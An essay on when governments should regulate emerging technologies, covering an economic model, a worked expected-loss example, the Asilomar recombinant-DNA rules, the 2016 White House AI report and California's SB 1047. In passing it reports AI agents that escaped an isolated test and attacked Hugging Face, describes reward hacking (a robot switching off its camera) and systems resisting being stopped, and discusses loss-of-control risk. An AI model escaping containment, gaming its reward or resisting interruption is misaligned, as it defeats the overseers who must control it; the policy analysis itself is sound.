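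Paradoxically, a better technology should spread more slowly, because its capacity for damage grows too and a short delay forgoes little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. The example discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so raising g_N from 2.6 to 3.8 percent shrinks ρ − g_N from 1.4 points to 0.2 and gives the formula's damage term seven times as much weight. The 60-year figure thus comes from a growth rate very close to the discount rate, where the model's results are most extreme. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), states explicitly that the paradox requires large damages.

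Private firms in the model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs by sector could correct this, but the government would have to know the likely damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder policy can still be better than doing nothing if the government lacks that knowledge. Under this policy, the government bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to adopt it.

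In this model, waiting means keeping the technology out of use, which somebody has to enforce from the beginning, whereas in political debate it usually means leaving companies alone while the technology spreads. The model's advice to go slowly therefore does not support postponing rules, although it can sound that way. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which the paper describes as a simplification. If people learn mainly through use, they will learn less during a long delay. The planner has no foreign rivals, and the model covers the use of a technology, not accidents during its development.

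### A worked example of when to act

A simpler calculation helps with the case where a government waits while the technology keeps advancing. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A risk is real with probability p and would cost L. A rule costs C. If the state makes the rule now, it removes a share e₀ of the risk. If the state learns first, it writes a better rule that removes a larger share, e₁, and it pays for that rule only if the risk proves real. But with probability d the harm arrives before the state has acted. The expected losses are

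$$\text{act now: } C+p(1-e_0)L$$

$$\text{wait: } p\,[\,dL+(1-d)(C+(1-e_1)L)\,].$$

Let p = 0.1, L = 1000, C = 20, e₀ = 0.4 and e₁ = 0.8. The expected loss from acting now is 20 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1000 = 80, whatever d is. The expected loss from waiting is 37.6 if d is 0.2 and 84.4 if d is 0.8. The two are equal when d is about 0.74, so with these numbers waiting is better unless the harm is quite likely to come first.

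Now suppose d is 0.8 and the state can spend 5 on experts who help it understand the risk and act sooner, which cuts d to 0.4. Waiting then costs 53.2, or 58.2 including the experts' pay, which is less than either acting at once or waiting without the experts. The state could pay up to 26.8 for the same improvement before acting at once became cheaper.

Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions can go into the same calculation. Suppose the state can pass the weak rule now and later replace it with the better one at no further cost:

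| Policy | Expected loss if d = 0.2 | Expected loss if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, rule stays as it is | 80 | 80 |
| Wait, then act | 37.6 | 84.4 |
| Act now, improve the rule later | 48 | 72 |

The rule that the state can improve beats plain waiting once d passes about 0.47, instead of 0.74. Much of the case for waiting therefore assumes that governments cannot easily fix early rules. Where they can, for instance because a law expires unless legislators renew it, they have less reason to wait.

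The example simplifies a good deal. It assumes that a late rule can be better than an early one, although by then the industry may be strong enough to weaken it. If the late rule is no better than the early one, the point at which waiting again becomes the worse choice falls to about 0.47. A badly aimed rule might increase the risk, which would make e₀ negative. Using a single figure for L also treats a disaster that kills everyone as merely a larger version of one from which a country recovers.

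The least realistic assumption is that a state that studies a danger learns for certain whether it is real. In practice, the state could wrongly dismiss a real danger. With the experts in place and d at 0.4, the expected loss rises from 58.2 to 69.9 if the state makes this mistake in a quarter of cases. If it misses the danger half the time, the loss reaches 81.6, and it would have done better to pass the weak rule at the start. False alarms would add to the loss, because the state would pass rules against dangers that do not exist.

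Nobody knows these quantities for AI. The probability that harm comes first is especially hard for a government to judge, because it depends on systems that companies have not yet released and few officials have seen.

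## Genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists made the first rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information, and to join pieces from different organisms. They had to judge the danger of the resulting recombinant DNA before anyone had seen it cause harm. A researcher can put recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may make the proteins they encode, such as human insulin.

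Scientists usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to tell him the experiment was dangerous. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI (Grace, 2015), Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

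Biologists feared that an escaped bacterium could spread cancer, produce botulinum toxin or pass on resistance to antibiotics. Allan Campbell, also at Stanford, worried about giving more species the genes for taking nitrogen from the air. He thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny, but disturbing the chemical cycles that support life would be far worse than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

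### From a letter to a condition of funding

At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority they voted to publish it. Baltimore (2022), one of the biologists involved, recalls that the academy was slow to respond, so Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee himself, which the academy later made official.

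In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but Grace found that everyone observed it. The committee also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines. The NIH did so that October, with 12 members from molecular biology and related fields.

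About 150 scientists, along with journalists and a few lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the conference centre where AI researchers would adopt their own principles in 2017. Four non-scientists had formal roles. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), written by one of the four, says their job was to explain how severely society would react if an escaped organism hurt people. On the last night, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened many listeners by describing the lawsuits that could follow. The organisers expected no consensus and hoped to avoid a vote the next day, but the participants insisted on one. They overwhelmingly backed the organisers' recommendations, although James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against them.

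The main idea was to match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and probably very small | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
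| Low | New organisms, but unlikely to cause more disease or upset ecosystems | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Some probability of a significant new pathogen or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria proven unable to spread outside |

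The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the first failed, and a laboratory that used a safer strain could sometimes use simpler facilities. The statement recommended that scientists defer experiments that were too dangerous for any level of containment, including work with toxin genes or the most dangerous pathogens. It also recommended that standards be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. Collingridge published similar advice five years later.

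The NIH committee then turned the statement into detailed rules. In August 1975, 48 biologists complained that a draft was weaker than what scientists had agreed at Asilomar, and the committee produced a stricter one by December. NIH director Donald Fredrickson heard outside opinions at a two-day public meeting and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

### Why laboratories complied

The guidelines were never a statute, and Johnson (1982) notes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that they at first bound only research supported by the NIH. That funding was enough to make most universities comply. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, explained in its 1981 review *Regulation of Genetic Engineering* that the NIH could suspend funding for an offending project or for every project at the same institution, so other laboratories could lose their grants because of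 one careless laboratory. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded.

The NIH also understood the science. It ran its own laboratories, and Maxine Singer, who co-signed the 1973 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, led a research section at its cancer institute. The NIH's advisory committee could catch mistakes that an ordinary official would have missed. For example, one application did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A committee member who knew the species pointed this out, and the committee rejected the application.

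Companies outside the funding system hesitated to follow the guidelines at first, mainly because they wanted to protect trade secrets. In 1980, the NIH gave them a voluntary procedure that offered some confidentiality. Grace reports that the companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. They had good reason to, because a court would probably have treated the guidelines as the standard of care in a negligence case, and Congress might have passed a stricter law. Drug companies already took many of the same precautions to keep their products pure.

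OTA found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules. But the NIH rarely inspected their plants, so it might not have known about violations, and it could not have punished them. The advisory committee reviewed industrial projects for more than a year before it gained an expert on fermentation, the process the companies used. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve projects over which it had no authority. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, since its mission was to promote the research it was supervising.

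### Relaxing the rules

By 1977 the evidence was reassuring. Tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger to people, and infectious-disease experts assembled by the NIH found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Other experiments showed that genes also pass between higher and lower organisms in nature.

The NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978 and made later changes easier. Anyone could comment on a proposed change, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided. In July 1981 the agency exempted research with the standard strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. Campbell, who had worried about the nitrogen genes, joined David Baltimore that year in proposing to make the guidelines entirely voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

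The strict early rules held back some American research. While they prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, for example, two European groups gained a head start of about a year. This was a modest loss for a precaution against a possible epidemic, but it would have been larger if the rules had been hard to change.

The case is weaker evidence on whether the precautions would have worked, because the danger turned out to be almost nonexistent. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Grace gives an example of how the value of precautions depends on the danger, in which a harmful organism escapes once a month and better safety procedures halve the rate. The procedures would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

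### Cambridge and Congress want more

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory Harvard wanted to build. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a citizens' board to review the research.

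Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research. The city manager rejected this in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) and appointed residents instead. Cambridge Day reports that they included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and that none had done biological research. Like a jury, they heard arguments from both sides. They spent 75 hours on testimony and 25 on deliberation, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

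The council turned nearly all the board's recommendations into law in February. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had tried to ban the research completely, voted for them. Institutions had to write safety manuals and train their staff, and a city committee would oversee the work. The board took only a few months and persuaded a divided city to accept research that half the council had been ready to stop, though a sceptic could say it mostly copied the NIH's rules. Its work is good evidence that people without technical training can judge a technical dispute if they have enough time and can question experts on both sides.

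Congress also considered a law. In March 1977 a federal committee under Fredrickson concluded that existing laws did not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the two main bills. Other proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium. Both main bills passed in committee, but neither came to a vote in the full House or Senate.

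OTA attributes the legislation's failure to three developments. The NIH had widened its advisory committee's role, scientists had come to think the risks were smaller, and they had lobbied hard against the stricter provisions, circulating reassuring reports as soon as they had them, some still in draft. Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in a ban. As far as anyone can tell, the scientists were right about the risk. But Congress had relied heavily on evidence from people who wanted the research to continue, and the country had no law that could have bound companies if later evidence had been worse.

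### What the scientists left out

Baltimore told the opening session at Asilomar that the meeting would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later explained that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that the ethics of future medicine would have distracted them from the immediate problem. Grace quotes Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, who objected that the meeting concentrated on experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse.

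The public had little part in the early decisions either. The committee that wrote the 1976 guidelines had one non-scientist. In 1978, more than two years after the main choices were made, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, added 14 members to the committee, including people from law and ethics. He also reserved a fifth of the seats on each institution's safety committee for outsiders.

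Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because they kept it to scientific questions. Their argument is convincing for laboratory safety, where the participants could agree on what counted as evidence. A few days of argument about eugenics and biological warfare would probably not have produced a containment scheme. But this justifies only holding that meeting separately, and somebody still had to arrange discussions of those other subjects. Berg and Baltimore themselves think the method is unsuited to disputes that are not mainly scientific, such as the one over stem cells.

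Hurlbut (2025) criticises Asilomar more broadly in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that its real legacy was a habit of scientific self-regulation, which may win public acceptance for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Berg believes instead that scientists earned trust by publicising the dangers of their own work. Both could be right about different decades. It is hard to know how much of the later distrust of biotechnology came from Asilomar, since companies and their products also gave people reasons for it.

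In February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting (Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Campos told them the gathering was an attempt to grapple with criticisms of the first one, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. People still disagreed about control. A participant writing for GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, heard scientists say they did not want anyone to govern them. The participant also complained that nobody asked why the public had lost trust. The meeting also covered organisms that are meant to live outdoors, where conventional containment such as the air locks of 1975 is little help. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* describes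 Marken's work on this subject for the meeting.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Grace studied Asilomar to learn whether early work on AI safety could succeed. The largest difference she found between the two cases was timing. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore recalled little discussion of dangers more than five years away. Most people preparing for advanced AI in 2015, by contrast, were thinking decades ahead. That difference has shrunk, but four other differences affect whether governments could repeat what the NIH did.

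The first is that frontier AI companies pay for their research with investments and sales, so no agency can stop a dangerous project by withdrawing a grant. Governments buy AI services and could attach conditions to their contracts, but a company with enough other customers could refuse. Grant conditions would mostly apply to university researchers, who do not train the largest models. To have the power over AI companies that the NIH had over universities, a government would probably need a law, and Congress failed to pass one even for genetic engineering.

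The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small. Even fewer organisations can train a frontier AI model today, which may help. Gene splicing became cheap within a few years, whereas training a frontier model is still very expensive. But the leading AI companies are in rival countries, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

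Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI now than it was in genetic engineering in 1975. Only a few companies took part in the 1975 discussions, and the moratorium mainly delayed academic work. Berg advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive, which is no longer possible for AI. The biotechnology companies' good behaviour still suggests that firms will follow voluntary standards when these cost little and help them in court. Ball's plan for private regulators relies on a similar incentive. That incentive would be weaker if a rule delayed a profitable model by several months.

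Containment is the hardest part of the biologists' approach for AI developers to copy. Developers can isolate a model during tests, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test, and companies normally build models to release them. Nobody has a reliable equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which would be a model that is capable in the laboratory but harmless outside it. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from biology for its 2023 policy. Biologists could lower their levels because the *E. coli* they exempted in 1981 was the same strain they had been testing for years, but an AI company that spends a year showing that a model is safe may already have replaced it with a more capable one.

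## The White House in 2016, which listened and decided to wait

In 2016 the White House held a public discussion, collected expert opinion and decided that fears about very advanced AI should have little effect on policy yet. It lacked the kind of power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists, and it did not try to gain it.

Progress in the field had surprised even specialists. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Elon Musk and other prominent people were also warning about machines that nobody could control. In May the administration set up a subcommittee with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer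 scientist, co-chaired it. The subcommittee's conclusions appeared on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

### What the White House heard

Between 24 May and 7 July, the White House held five public workshops with universities and other outside partners. More than 2,000 people attended. Many speakers at the first workshop wanted to concentrate on present problems. According to Conn's account for the Future of Life Institute, *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016), Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, put jobs and privacy first and argued that there was ample time to deal with human-level AI later.

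The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, spoke there. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper with Amodei as lead author, uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera, which researchers call reward hacking. Andrew Moore, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended listing the bad outcomes an AI system might cause and testing for each, since nobody could yet understand the algorithms by looking inside them.

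The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints parts of 14. MIRI picked passages about safety and the long term, so the excerpts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics:

- Scalable oversight: keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people can check it only occasionally.
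- Interruptibility: making sure that a system has no incentive to resist being stopped.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from satisfying the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
- Value learning: working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not fully rational.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, replied that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. It did not want "false perceptions of threat" to hold back research. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. It argued that private ventures were already ahead in thinking about advanced AI, citing OpenAI, then a non-profit. But Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, told the White House that public funding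 could help researchers start on the problem before anything serious went wrong.

The people most worried about AI did not necessarily ask for the most government action. AAAI, despite its scepticism, suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as financial trading, so that people could still supervise them. MIRI recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" and asked for research instead. The council found that the commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that time.

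### "Almost exactly the same" policies

The council accepted the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about such systems were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund some research on the longer term. The council concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

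The forecast was less certain than it sounded. The council's covering letter called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, but one of its footnotes gave 2030 as the early end of expert opinion. It also cited a survey in which half the researchers saw at least an even chance of general AI by 2040. About two-thirds of those respondents had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, so they may have expected it sooner than their colleagues did. Another footnote reported that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which is as much a reason to distrust a confident late date as a confident early one.

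If the right policies really were the same either way, the date would matter little. The claim holds up well for research. Two of Bostrom's four topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also among the five problems Amodei illustrated with a cleaning robot. A government that cared only about household robots would have had reason to fund research on both.

The case for waiting is less convincing for other policies. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called for two measures that the council had not recommended. He argued that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and that the government should search for powerful AI systems around the world, as it does for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He suspected that officials had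 understated AI's impact to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence of this.

An official who thought there was a real chance of losing control of AI could have added a good deal to the government's plans:

| Area | Plans and practice in 2016 | Possible additions for long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Technical experts to help agencies regulate products such as cars | A permanent team to study the most advanced systems |
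| Testing | Test sites for drones and self-driving vehicles | Laboratories and methods for testing general-purpose AI |
| Monitoring | Companies asked to keep officials informed | A legal duty to report |
| Other countries | Exchange of information and joint research | Early talks about inspections or shared limits |

None of these additions would have stopped a company from building anything, and most would have cost little compared with the $1.1 billion the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. But they would have been largely wasted if the fears were groundless, so the choice of policies depended on how likely the danger was.

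Even a small chance that the danger was real could have justified hiring experts. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, experts who help the government act sooner cost 5 and reduce the expected loss by 312p, where p is the probability that the danger is real. They are therefore worth hiring if p is above about 1.6 percent. The real figures are unknown, but an official could have been unpersuaded by Bostrom and still thought a small testing team was worth the money.

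### Signs that general AI was approaching

The council did want some warning. Officials asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was getting closer, and received three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system would gradually handle a wider range of less structured work. One example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- **Unified methods.** One technique would do jobs that had previously needed several.
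- **Solutions to particular technical problems.** Researchers most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. For instance, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that the subcommittee watch for such milestones, revise the list as knowledge advanced and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that the government follow progress abroad and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone soon.

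Progress on transfer learning came almost at once. In November 2016, Google researchers described a system that could translate between Japanese and Korean, though they had trained it only to translate between each language and English. Chatbots in 2026 translate between dozens of languages and write Russian verse without a separate model for each task. Methods have also largely converged. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, now works for text, images, speech and computer code.

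Progress on broader tasks has been mixed. AI agents can carry out long, loosely specified jobs on a computer, but no robot yet seems able to clean a house as well as a person. People still disagree about whether the systems of 2026 count as general AI. The milestones were still a sensible choice, because at least two of the three kinds of progress came well before anyone could settle that question.

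Their weakness was that the council tied no government action to them. It did not recommend, for example, that the government start testing models once transfer learning worked. Officials also depended on companies to volunteer information, although the council warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training.

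President Obama was also counting on advance warning. In an interview with Wired, which MIRI quotes, he said it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it was three or five decades away, he said, then "our kids, or our grandkids, are going to be able to see it coming". This assumed that the signs would appear long before the technology arrived, and that somebody in government would still be looking for them.

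### After the change of administration

Donald Trump won the election four weeks after the report came out. The outgoing administration had time to finish one of the council's requests, a study of automation and jobs, which the Executive Office of the President published in December. The study called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out. In March 2017 the new treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on the administration's radar.

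The White House science office then had no confirmed director for nearly two years. The 2016 subcommittee survived, working under a senior committee on AI that the administration created in 2018. Congress set up a commission on AI and national security the same year. The committee and the commission were concerned mainly with American leadership and competition with China. Officials were still following the field, but none seems to have published an update of the milestones. A private project at Stanford, the AI Index, began publishing yearly figures on AI progress in 2017, and governments came to rely on it.

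### A permanent commission for Britain

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House report. The committee says it took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Members hoped to be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

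Some of the same private groups advised both governments. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists written submissions from AAAI, Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom's institute and its allies proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also wanted a commission. Its chief executive complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

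The committee agreed with the White House that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but thought careful scrutiny had to begin immediately. It recommended a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, people from industry and members of the public. The commission would set out principles and advise the government on any rules needed to limit AI's development. According to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, the MP Tania Mathias welcomed the companies' new Partnership on AI but said that it "does not absolve the government of its responsibilities".

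The government published its response on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in choosing principles and regulation, which is much vaguer than a promise to create a commission. No standing commission at the Turing Institute followed. By 2018 the government had an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* says the centre advises the government and regulators on the ethics of data and AI, so it took on some of the work the committee had in mind.

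### Judging the decision

Given what people knew in 2016, the White House was right not to regulate advanced AI. Hardly anyone had asked it to. MIRI called the policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. The AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) was more enthusiastic, writing in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* that the council "wisely ignores" the idea of machines overtaking people, though he criticised it for leaving several hard questions to later studies. A law would also probably have covered the wrong systems, because the council's main case studies were cars and drones, and the transformer did not exist yet.

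The council's failure to prepare is harder to defend than its decision to wait, even given only what it knew at the time. It knew that forecasts were unreliable, that some experts expected general AI by 2030 and that companies might become more secretive. Each of these was a reason to give some office the staff and legal authority to keep monitoring AI development. The British committee had much the same evidence and at least asked for a permanent body.

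Later events make the forecast look worse. General AI may still be some way off, but ChatGPT appeared only six years after the report, and in 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. When the White House issued a long executive order on AI that year, the government still had no agency responsible for testing frontier models. The National Science Foundation's safety grants also began only that year, although the council had recommended long-term safety research whether or not the fears were justified.

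The main harm from the delay so far is lost preparation, since no catastrophe has resulted from it. How much the country lost is uncertain. Tests designed for the AI of 2016 would have been of little use on a chatbot, but experienced staff could have moved on to the newer systems. The next administration could have closed a new testing office, though this would have been harder if Congress had created the office by law.

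## California, from endorsing private principles to writing its own law

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, a year after AI researchers and company leaders had adopted them. By the end of 2026, the state's governor wanted the power to shut down a dangerous AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them without federal help.

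### A resolution in 2018

Kevin Kiley, a Republican state assemblyman, introduced the resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and he recommended the principles largely by naming their supporters, who included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Senate passed the resolution unanimously that August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

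The resolution supported the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It required nothing of agencies or companies, which helps to explain the unanimous vote. The principles call for controls on self-improving systems, but the resolution did not require anyone to write them.

The California Assembly later took up a nearly identical measure. According to its analysis, six years amounts to "several lifetimes" in technology, yet the principles were still as relevant as before. Principles this general hardly go out of date, but a company can endorse them without changing what it does.

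### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. Because a model had to meet both thresholds, falling computing prices would not have brought small companies under the law. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds. Wiener's bill applied mainly to models that did not exist yet, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about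 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

He wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer's duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and make sure it could promptly shut down every copy under its control.
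- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the California Legislature's digest of the bill adds that the attorney general could demand the unredacted report. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

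The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. If the computing cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, supported the bill, as did Musk, many Hollywood actors and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Supporters argued that it mostly made companies do what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead. Others feared that developers might stop publishing open models, whose parameters anyone can download, if they could be held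 responsible for what strangers did with them. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* also describes this concern, which mattered to university researchers who could not afford to train large models of their own.

Anthropic took a middle position. It asked Wiener to let the state act mainly after harm had occurred, and he accepted some of its amendments. The company then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Two years later, Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block training before any harm had occurred.

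### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that its rules were misdirected. He wrote that the bill selected models by size and cost, but smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes his warning that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

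The complaints that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much are consistent, because both follow if size is a poor measure of danger.

The complaint about small models is strongest for biology. A model trained only on genetic or protein data might help someone design a pathogen with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. That is a good reason to add a rule for such models, but not to exempt the largest ones. Size is a better guide to the risk of losing control. A system needs broad abilities to plan, write code and get round barriers before it can escape its developer, and these abilities have generally appeared first in the largest models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI, a company the bill was plainly written to cover.

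The complaint about context applies well to software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but less well to a general model that could help build a weapon, because the developer cannot know in advance who will ask for that help.

Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis when leading AI researchers had helped shape it. He also pointed out that the veto left companies under no binding restrictions, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. He was right about the immediate effect. Although Newsom agreed in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to a later California Assembly summary, he offered no rule to replace the bill.

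### Borrowed experts

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, the Governor of California (2024) announced that he would work with outside experts, and signed a law that expanded the emergency services office's work on threats from generative AI. Three people led the experts' working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. TIME reports that they took comments from more than 60 experts. The first name on their report was Rishi Bommasani, who had argued in 2024 for a high standard of evidence before governments commit themselves.

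In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already occurred. They observed that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Their historical examples included the tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

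The group warned that the chance to set effective rules might not last, and that inaction could do extreme harm if the most serious predictions were right. It had new evidence for its warning. TIME notes that Anthropic had said in May 2025 that its latest models might help a would-be terrorist make a biological weapon, and that an OpenAI model reportedly outperformed 94 percent of virologists on one test.

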